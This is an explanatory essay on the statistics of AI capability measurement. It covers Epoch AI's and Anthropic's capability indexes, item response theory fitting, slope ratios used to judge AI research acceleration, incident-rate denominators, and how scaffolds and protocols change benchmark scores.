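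Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130. Epoch AI fixes the scores of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those scores have no margin of error. Uncertainty about the anchors' capabilities instead becomes uncertainty in other models' scores. For example, if GPT-5 were really 10% further above Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the benchmark results suggested, GPT-5 would stay at 150, but a newer model at 170 would fall to about 166.

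### What benchmark averages leave out

The Rosetta Stone paper used average scores because results on single questions were not available for many benchmarks. As the paper points out, a benchmark's weight therefore depends on whether its questions are entered as one benchmark or several. If Epoch AI split MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, MMLU would count roughly twice, even though the models' answers would be the same.

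Averages also discard information about which questions a model got right. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates under IRT if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination. An index of averages gives both models the same score. It also can't be used to look for items that favour one developer's models or that have leaked into training data.

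The index also assumes that each benchmark's average score follows a logistic curve as ability rises, which may not be true. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, all with a discrimination of 1. As ability rises from 0 to 1, the average score rises from 50% to 55%. As ability rises from 3 to 4, it rises from 75% to 87%. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, but this benchmark's curve is nearly flat there, so the index would misjudge the gaps between models scoring around 50%. Most real benchmarks have a smoother mix of difficulties, which makes the error smaller, but their curves still differ in shape.

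Despite all this, the equation fits reasonably well. It explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Some of its errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while on GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Any mix of benchmarks therefore favors some models over others, and including more coding benchmarks in an index would raise Claude's score.

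### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to track its own models and calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The index, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, uses the same equation, but its data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Anthropic counts each setting of a model, such as with or without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model and uses the highest-scoring setting for its trend line.

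Only a few models and evaluations connect the internal results to the public ones, as model B alone did in the example. A mistake in a few of their scores could shift all the Claude models relative to other companies' models. It would have much less effect on the gaps between Claude models, which share many internal benchmarks. The AECI is therefore more useful for comparing Claude models with each other than for comparing them with GPT models.

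Anthropic warns that its AECI values are not comparable with Epoch AI's ECI values. Readers can easily forget this because both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and their numbers look alike. A model with an AECI of 160 could have an ECI well above or below 160.

Anthropic says it is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It uses the ones it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the margin of error around its score. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't check Anthropic's numbers without the internal results.

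### Old scores change with every recalculation

Each time Anthropic adds models or evaluations, it fits the whole index again, and the old models get new values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, and the one that Anthropic published in September for its successor, Mythos 5.1, give these figures with 95% intervals:

| Model | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
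| Mythos Preview | 158.91 (156.19–162.84) | – |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 (157.32–165.39) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
| Opus 5 | – | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) |

Mythos 5's score fell by 1.83 points in three months, although the model had not become worse. Anthropic describes such shifts as well within its error bars, and the June interval did extend about 4 points either side of the estimate. But the gaps between models are also within the error bars. Mythos 5 led Mythos Preview by 2.38 points in June, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 1.25 points apart in September.

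A reader who mixes the two columns can get the order wrong. Mythos 5's June score is 0.56 points above Opus 5's September score, but in the September column Opus 5 is 1.27 points ahead. Mixing columns also changes the size of a lead. Mythos 5.1 leads Mythos 5 by 2.52 points if both values come from September, but by 0.69 if the older model's value comes from June. Refitting is still useful because it gives every model a value based on the latest data, and values from the same fit are safe to compare.

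The system cards list the number of results behind each estimate, which is apparently the number of benchmarks each model was run on. For Mythos 5, this number rose from 67 to 97 between the two fits, so almost a third of the results in the second fit were new. Mythos 5.1, at the top of the table, had only 46 results and the widest interval.

The intervals themselves need some care. Anthropic computes them by fitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Two such samples share most of their benchmarks, so their results tend to be close. For a simple average of n benchmarks with standard deviation s, the variance between samples of this kind is

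s²/(0.8n) − s²/n = s²/(4n)

The usual variance of an average is s²/n, so the spread across the refits is only half the usual standard error. The AECI isn't a simple average, but by the same reasoning its intervals could be about half as wide as ordinary 95% confidence intervals that account for the choice of benchmarks.

Two models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily tied, however. Leaving out an unusually easy benchmark may raise or lower both scores together, so the gap between them can vary less than either score. The best check would be to count how many of the 100 refits put Mythos 5.1 above Opus 5. It is reasonable to conclude from the published intervals alone that the three models in the September column are about equally capable, but their order is much less certain. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 as about equally capable.

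### Fitting IRT with few or similar models

Evaluators who fit IRT to individual questions often have a few dozen models and thousands of questions, whereas a school exam usually has far more students than questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the estimates. They took realistic item parameters and spreads of capability from six widely used benchmarks, simulated models' answers under three common versions of IRT, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods. Two of the methods are long established (marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo), and two are designed for large amounts of data (variational inference and a neural network). They ran 18,000 combinations of conditions.

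The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods handled large benchmarks but could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models, or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues generated the answers from IRT models, so these failures occurred even though the data fit the theory exactly. The methods could do worse on real benchmarks, which fit the theory at best approximately.

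An item's difficulty is hard to estimate precisely from a small number of models. If 27 out of 30 equally able models get an item right, the log-odds of success have a standard error of √(1/27 + 1/3), or about 0.6. The estimated difficulty could easily be wrong by more than one unit, which is the distance between neighbouring models in the example above. With 900 right out of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.1. Discrimination is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how success changes between weak and strong models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) summarises the simulation study and reports that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well.

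Related models can also bias the estimates. If ten of the thirty models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, they may all fail the same items for the same reason, making those items look harder than they are for models in general. Gaps in the range of ability also cause problems. A sample of 20 small models and 10 frontier models may have none in between, so it provides little information about items of medium difficulty, and an estimation method that assumes a bell curve will treat the gap as if it contained models.

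None of this applies directly to the ECI. Each score it uses is an average over many questions, which removes much of the noise in single answers, and the index estimates only two main parameters for each of 41 benchmarks, rather than for each of thousands of items. But its models are just as closely related to each other, and the newest benchmarks have few scores from models that do well on them. Rosetta Stone says that it probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks for this reason.

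*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a larger item-level study, with a fit to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. After the fit, 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance on the full set. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that every item's parameters are right, because errors in individual items can average out. According to *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating new data from one's own fitted model and checking whether the same method recovers the parameters used in the simulation. This takes little work, and without it an evaluator can't tell whether a sample of, say, 60 models is large enough to estimate the parameters reliably.

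### Whether equal steps on the index are equal

Even with perfect data, a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals in this sense.

Its main exhibit is the contrast between two well-known graphs. The best models' scores on the ECI rise in roughly a straight line, by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards. One graph suggests steady progress and the other an explosion, but they are nearly the same picture with a different vertical axis. The Rosetta Stone paper fitted this relation between the two measures:

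time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Each extra 0.19 units of capability doubles the time horizon, so the paper's linear trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to METR's time horizon growing by a factor of 7.6 a year. The relation explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For the AECI, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found more than 99%, using values read off Anthropic's graph. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two measures that rise steadily from one model generation to the next will correlate strongly.

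Which advances count as large depends on whether they are measured in minutes or in doublings, and the models' results can't determine which measure is right. Before the March 2026 correction, METR's estimates on version 1.1 were 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 1106, 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 550 minutes, more than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but only 1.4 doublings, compared with 6.5 from GPT-4 1106 to Opus 4.5.

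The size of each step on an IRT scale depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 95% to 98% takes almost as much extra capability as going from 50% to 73%. On the normal curve, which looks very similar and often fits as well, it takes about a third less than going from 50% to 73%. The essay describes this as a relatively minor problem, and an index of many benchmarks reduces it, because harder benchmarks can still distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, the range where the two curves nearly agree.

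A bigger problem, according to the essay, is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would climb quickly even if progress were slowing. The equation can separate this effect from real progress by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if every benchmark has the same logistic shape once it is shifted and stretched. The half-easy, half-hard benchmark above does not have this shape. Without the assumption of a common shape, the data can only rank the models. The essay adds that the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and METR's time horizons could be an artefact of how people built the tests, in which case the two measures don't corroborate each other.

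### What the index is good for anyway

A single number is a sensible summary of a model's benchmark results, even though the essay is right that the scale's intervals are conventions. A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). Part of this agreement comes from including models of very different strength. The correlations would probably be weaker among the few best models, where specialisation matters more.

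An ECI value also has a meaning that doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, because Epoch AI converts it into the score a model with that value should get on each benchmark. If a model starts 7 points below a benchmark's difficulty, the published slopes imply that a year's rise of 14 points should take its score from about 36% to 64% on WeirdML, or from 19% to 81% on ARC-AGI. Readers can check these predictions even if they doubt that ECI points are a natural unit of capability.

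The index also predicts other results better than most single benchmarks do. It explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons, while GPQA Diamond scores explained 75% and the median benchmark explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

Some conclusions don't require the index to have equal intervals. For example, the claim that one model matches another's capability with a sixth of the training compute requires only that the two be equal on the index, and any increasing transformation of the scale would keep them equal. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to a factor of 50. However, its calculation assumes a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of compute.

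Sudden changes in a trend are also less sensitive to the choice of scale than gradual ones. A smooth transformation, such as the exponential, can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp corner. A corner in the trend therefore needs another explanation, such as faster progress or a change in the benchmarks. But corners are hard to distinguish from curves when there are only a handful of frontier models a year.

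### Rating what tasks demand

The indexes described so far estimate the difficulty of their tests from the models' own results, so new results can change old scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead uses 18 written rubrics to rate each question by what it demands, such as particular kinds of knowledge or reasoning. One of the scales, inspired by IRT, is "unguessability", or how hard it is to get the question right by guessing. The paper then measures a model's ability on a scale by how its success rate falls as the demand rises. It applies this method to 15 language models and 63 tasks.

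Suppose a question about drug doses is rated 4 for medical knowledge and 2 for reasoning. A model that usually succeeds up to level 3 on knowledge and level 5 on reasoning will probably fail it, and the ratings identify medical knowledge as the reason. An overall index would give this model a single middling score, which could not predict that it would fail this question but pass a logic puzzle. The ratings also don't change when new models are released, so scores from different years refer to the same levels as long as the raters and rubrics stay the same.

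That condition is hard to meet because the ratings are now part of the test. If an AI model does the rating and a newer version replaces it, questions may move up or down a level, which would change every ability estimate. The profiles also need a rule for combining demands. Some abilities can compensate for each other. For example, a person who can't see a friend's face clearly may recognise the voice. For other abilities, the weakest one sets the limit. A profile will give wrong predictions if it uses the wrong rule for the abilities involved.

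Rated demands don't provide equal intervals either, because the step from level 2 to level 3 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks shows that even human working time doesn't provide equal intervals, although it has a true zero and equal units.

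## Rates and ratios in claims about trends

Many claims about AI compare rates rather than scores, for example that progress is twice as fast as it used to be or that incidents per user have fallen by a quarter. A change in how people measure either the numerator or the denominator of a rate can create or hide a trend.

### Trailing and forward ratios

A trailing ratio divides a figure by one from an earlier period, while a forward ratio divides it by one from a later period, which usually has to be projected. For example, investors divide a share price by last year's profits (trailing) or by next year's expected profits (forward).

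Suppose an AI company has these figures, with usage in millions of requests:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 (projected) |
| Incidents | – | 30 | 45 | – |
| Incidents over the previous year's usage | – | 0.30 | 0.225 | – |
| Incidents over the next year's usage | – | 0.075 | 0.056 | – |

The trailing and forward ratios both fall by 25% from year two to year three. Dividing by usage in the same year also gives a 25% fall, from 0.15 to 0.1125. The three methods agree because usage doubles every year.

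Mixing trailing and forward ratios misstates the trend. A trailing ratio for year two followed by a forward ratio for year three gives a fall from 0.30 to 0.056, or 81%. The opposite mix gives a threefold rise, from 0.075 to 0.225. In any one year the trailing ratio is four times the forward ratio, because usage quadruples between the two denominators, so switching methods divides or multiplies the true change by four. Few people would do this within one table, but it could easily happen if the two figures came from separate reports.

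Even a consistent choice of denominator can mislead. A forward ratio depends on a forecast. If usage in year four turned out to be 500 instead of 800, the forward ratio for year three would be 0.09, and the 25% fall would become a 20% rise. A trailing ratio needs no forecast, but it misleads when growth speeds up. If usage had jumped to 800 in year three, with the same 0.1125 incidents per million requests, there would have been 90 incidents and the trailing ratio would have risen by half, to 0.45, even though incidents per request had fallen from the year before. Usage in the same year is the better denominator when it is available.

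### How Anthropic measured acceleration

In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began reporting a "slope ratio" for the AECI, its index of results from many benchmarks. To calculate the ratio, Anthropic plots the index against time, picks one model as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the index has risen twice as fast since the breakpoint. This is a trailing comparison because the baseline is always an earlier period.

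Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of the late slope to the early slope ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes are nearly identical, so almost all of the difference in the ratio comes from the late segment, which covers only two months in the second case.

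Simple arithmetic shows why a short segment gives such a large ratio. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points a year, and then one model lands 6 points above that line. If the late slope runs straight from the break to the new model, the ratio is:

ratio = 1 + 6 / (14 × years since the break)

The ratio is 3.6 with the break two months earlier, 1.9 with it six months earlier, and 1.4 with it a year earlier, though the model and its score are the same in all three cases. A steadier measure of the jump is how far ahead of schedule the model is, here 6/14 of a year, or about five months. By Anthropic's own calculation, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the old line, so it was also roughly five months early.

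The slope ratio doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero or unit, because both cancel out, but it assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The ratio also depends on which models are included, and Anthropic leaves out any model that does not set a new record. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview and scored lower, so they did not affect the ratio, even though they landed on the old trend line.

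Anthropic checked whether the bend was unusual. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models. The size of the bend varied a lot under these tests, but its direction remained upward.

### A backward-looking measure and a forward-looking threshold

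Anthropic wanted the slope ratio for a decision about risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, even though a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 appears to meet or nearly meet it.

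One of its reasons was that the threshold concerns a model's effect on future progress, while the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it. If AI sped up that work, the help came from earlier models, and nobody could yet observe how Mythos Preview would affect the development of later ones. A high slope ratio therefore can't show that the newest model has crossed the threshold.

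The same reasoning weakens Anthropic's own use of the measure. Anthropic reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. But a ratio of 1 would show this only for the models that helped to build the latest one. The latest model could still accelerate the next round of research. AI could also be making a growing contribution while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, keeps the overall pace steady.

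Anthropic gave three further reasons. It interviewed the staff involved and traced the gains to human research, although it could not publish the details. When it followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than claimed. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power.

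The productivity figure drew criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what it could mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy without its AI tools if each technical employee could do four hours of work in one. The baseline also matters, because the survey asked about uplift relative to no AI assistance. If the previous model already tripled productivity, a fourfold uplift means the new one raised it by only a third.

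Critics also disputed how much productivity gains speed up progress. Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity uplift it observed, or roughly 40×. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated that a true 4× uplift would already speed up progress by about 1.75×. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, so a 4× uplift would speed up progress by only about 1.3×. Greenblatt's estimate implies a power of about 0.4. The survey results cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

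### A single jump or a faster pace

A single jump in scores and a lasting acceleration give the same slope ratio at first, but the two diverge as new models arrive. After a jump, later scores rise parallel to the old trend line and the ratio falls back towards 1, whereas after an acceleration they keep moving further from that line.

In June 2026, Anthropic interpreted the results for its next model, Mythos 5, as a single jump. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, so the trend seemed to have shifted up without getting steeper. Anthropic called this inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

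The evidence for that claim was thin. The two models came out two months apart, and their scores differed by 2.4 points, which is about what the old pace of 14 points a year predicts. If the pace had doubled, the difference would have been about 4.8 points. Both scores have wide margins of error, so the two rates are hard to tell apart over only two months.

Five months later, an outside review reached a different result. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). By the arithmetic above, a single 6-point jump would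 raise a one-year slope ratio to only about 1.4, just below that interval.

That makes a lasting acceleration more likely than it seemed in June, but METR's estimate also depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across treatments of the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

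News outlets changed the comparison period when they reported the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A year earlier was November 2025, just after METR's breakpoint, and on METR's fitted lines the index was already rising at the new, faster rate. The ratio to a year earlier would therefore be 1. The doubling is relative to the average pace over the nineteen months before the break.

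A second dispute concerned how close AI had come to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. The company's August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version of the report called it plausible that the figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Estimates of this kind are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "less than two" was misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

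### Testing for acceleration on several metrics

Anthropic's method assumes two straight lines and measures how much their slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead tests which of eight curves best predicts data that was not used to fit it. The candidates range from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the following six months, added the next model and repeated the process.

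It applied this test to its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three metrics, two separate lines performed best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Because the two lines can differ in both level and slope, they can distinguish a jump in capability from a faster pace of improvement, which a slope ratio alone can't do.

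A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Another is that Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to show an acceleration. The three metrics that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because computers can check the answers automatically. Because of this overlap, the three metrics are not independent evidence that AI as a whole has sped up.

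A company that releases models more often adds more points to the recent part of a graph, which can make progress look faster. Epoch AI also checked for this effect by repeating the analysis with a value for every day instead of one for each release, and the main conclusions did not change. But several other accelerating curves fitted individual metrics well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

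A baseline that starts before this bend includes the slower growth, which raises later ratios. On the public index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but Epoch AI puts the rise for non-reasoning models at only 6. If a frontier rose at 6 points a year until that month and at 14 from then on, its average over METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, would be about 11.5. Continuing at 14 would then give a ratio of 1.2 without any new acceleration. This probably matters little for Anthropic's own models, whose trend the company describes as straight since early 2024, but it could matter for an index of the whole industry.

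### Incident counts and exposure

Claims about safety often give a count with no denominator. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or twice as many people may be using AI. The count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators know how many miles the cars drive and can calculate crashes per million miles.

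For most other uses, it isn't even obvious what to count. In a hospital, the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision a doctor makes with an AI recommendation, or every patient visit in which an AI system is active. Suppose adverse events rise from 20 to 30 in a year, while visits rise from 10,000 to 12,000 and AI outputs rise from 100,000 to 300,000 because the hospital has installed more monitoring software. Adverse events then rise by 25% per visit but fall by 50% per output. The rate per visit is closer to what patients care about, though as Santoro notes, no such rate can show that AI caused the harm. Showing that requires a comparison with similar patients treated without AI.

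Money is a convenient measure of exposure because companies already record it, but it changes with prices as well as use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 in October 2026, 62% more than in September. OpenAI said that part of such an increase can come from switching to more expensive models. If incidents had stayed constant, incidents per dollar would have fallen by 38% in a month, and some of that fall might have come only from the change in price.

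The numerator is not fixed either. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses a language model to sort reports of AI incidents by type and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts agreed only modestly with each other about severity, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the models agreed with the experts' consensus on legal risk levels less often than chance would predict. Replacing the classifier could therefore change a year's count of "high-risk" incidents even if the reports were the same. MIT plans to reclassify all the old reports with its improved model and prompts, which should keep the new series consistent, but charts from before the update will not match those from after it.

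### OpenAI's success rates on research tasks

The mix of items in a denominator can also change while its label stays the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

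The denominator is whatever mix of tasks researchers chose to delegate, which OpenAI did not hold fixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

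An invented example with just two kinds of task shows how much the mix could matter:

| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% | 55% | 50% | 70% |
| Coding | 80% | 15% | 50% | 22% |
| All tasks | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

The overall rate doubles, as OpenAI's did. But if the October agents had faced the March mix of tasks, they would have succeeded at 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 22%, or about 32%. Better agents would then account for 9 points of the 23-point increase. With the October mix for both months, they would account for 11. Statisticians call this standardisation and use it to compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age. OpenAI could do the same if it has success rates for each type of task in both months.

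Changes in the real mix of work could have raised or lowered the overall rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, shows a notable increase in monitoring work, which would raise the rate if agents were already good at it. It also describes researchers delegating more high-level work, which would probably lower the rate. Models did much better on fixed tests over the same months, so the agents almost certainly improved, but the doubling doesn't measure by how much.

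The September report's denominator also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so the two reports' numbers don't form a single series.

In its nearest equivalent, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The denominator is all of that work, weighted by how long it would take people, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks. An agent could succeed at nearly every task it receives and still lead very little of the work.

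An experiment can avoid the problem by fixing the task in advance. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. Participants had no choice about what to delegate, so such choices can't explain the difference. However, the result covers only one task, which had an unusually clear goal.

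### Points, error rates and odds

Two people can describe the same change in success rate very differently even if they agree on every number. This table expresses OpenAI's two results, and a rise from 98% to 99%, in four ways:

| Change | Percentage points | Success rate | Failure rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 99% | +1 | 1.01 times | Down 50% | 2.0 times |
| 23% to 46% | +23 | 2.0 times | Down 30% | 2.9 times |
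| 13% to 35% | +22 | 2.7 times | Down 25% | 3.6 times |

A one-point rise from 98% to 99% halves the error rate from 2% to 1% and roughly doubles the odds from 49 to 99. A one-point rise from 50% to 51% cuts the error rate by only 2% and raises the odds by 4%.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. OpenAI's agents improved more on the shorter tasks when measured by points or failure rate, but more on the longer tasks when measured by success rate or odds.

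Which measure to use depends on the question. Percentage points are best for counting extra successes, since one point is ten more in every thousand attempts. The failure rate matters more when each failure does serious harm or when a job has many steps. If errors are independent and any error ruins a 100-step job, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of such jobs, while one at 99% will finish 37%. Odds suit estimates of ability, because in the simplest IRT model a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item.

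When accuracy is near 100%, failure rates and odds depend on very few errors. On a 500-question test, scores of 98% and 99% correspond to 10 errors and 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mistakes in the answer key can also account for many of these errors.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. A chatbot that answers a million medical questions a year with 98% accuracy makes 20,000 mistakes. If its accuracy rises to 99% while its use doubles, it still makes 20,000.

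## How prompts, tools and computing budgets change scores

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6's best program was 190 times as fast as the original when the model used Anthropic's standard scaffold, and 427 times as fast when it used an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 8 hours to make the kernel 200 times as fast and about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 therefore falls just short of the 8-hour mark with the standard scaffold but passes the 40-hour mark with the experimental one.

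### Two questions about the same model

The figure of 190× shows how well Opus 4.6 does under a fixed protocol. The figure of 427× is closer to how well it does when people try hard to get its best work. These are different estimands. If s(m, π) is the expected score of model m under protocol π, they are:

fixed-protocol performance = s(m, π₀)

best-effort performance = the largest s(m, π) over all protocols π that somebody could realistically use

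Here π₀ is a single protocol that the evaluator uses for every model. The items and the grader stay the same in both.

Evaluators can't try every protocol, so a model's true best score may be higher than any they have found. A reported best can also be too high if someone tries twenty scaffolds and publishes the top score without rerunning that scaffold. Best-effort performance can rise after a model's release because people keep finding better ways to use the model.

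A fixed protocol suits people who compare models or track progress, since they need matching conditions. People who assess danger care more about best-effort performance, because criminals don't have to work within an evaluator's limits. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticises developers for calling models safe on the basis of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, METR got a score of 0.51 from Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic got only 0.21. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the difference between the two setups was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic did warn that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

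The kernel task shows what happens when somebody mixes the two estimands. These are the best speedups in Anthropic's system cards, including the ones for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 252× | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 190× | 427× |
| Opus 4.7 | 372× | – |
| Mythos Preview | 399× | – |
| Mythos 5 | 431× | – |

With the standard scaffold, Mythos Preview more than doubled Opus 4.6's result. But the highest published figure for each model puts Mythos Preview slightly below Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 barely above it. The experimental scaffold might have helped the other models just as much, but without their results with it, we can't rank the models by the best score each can achieve.

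Even the figures in the standard column may not rank the models reliably, because each is the best of several runs, and one lucky run can change the order. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as substantially better at this task than earlier models, although its best standard run was slower than Opus 4.5's.

### Scaffolds and tools

METR's switch from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect shows that a new scaffold can change the gaps between models even if the tasks stay the same. Besides the three models discussed earlier, METR ran two stronger ones on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times as long as Sonnet 4.5's under Vivaria, but only 1.6 times under Inspect. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 31-fold under Vivaria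 and 45-fold under Inspect.

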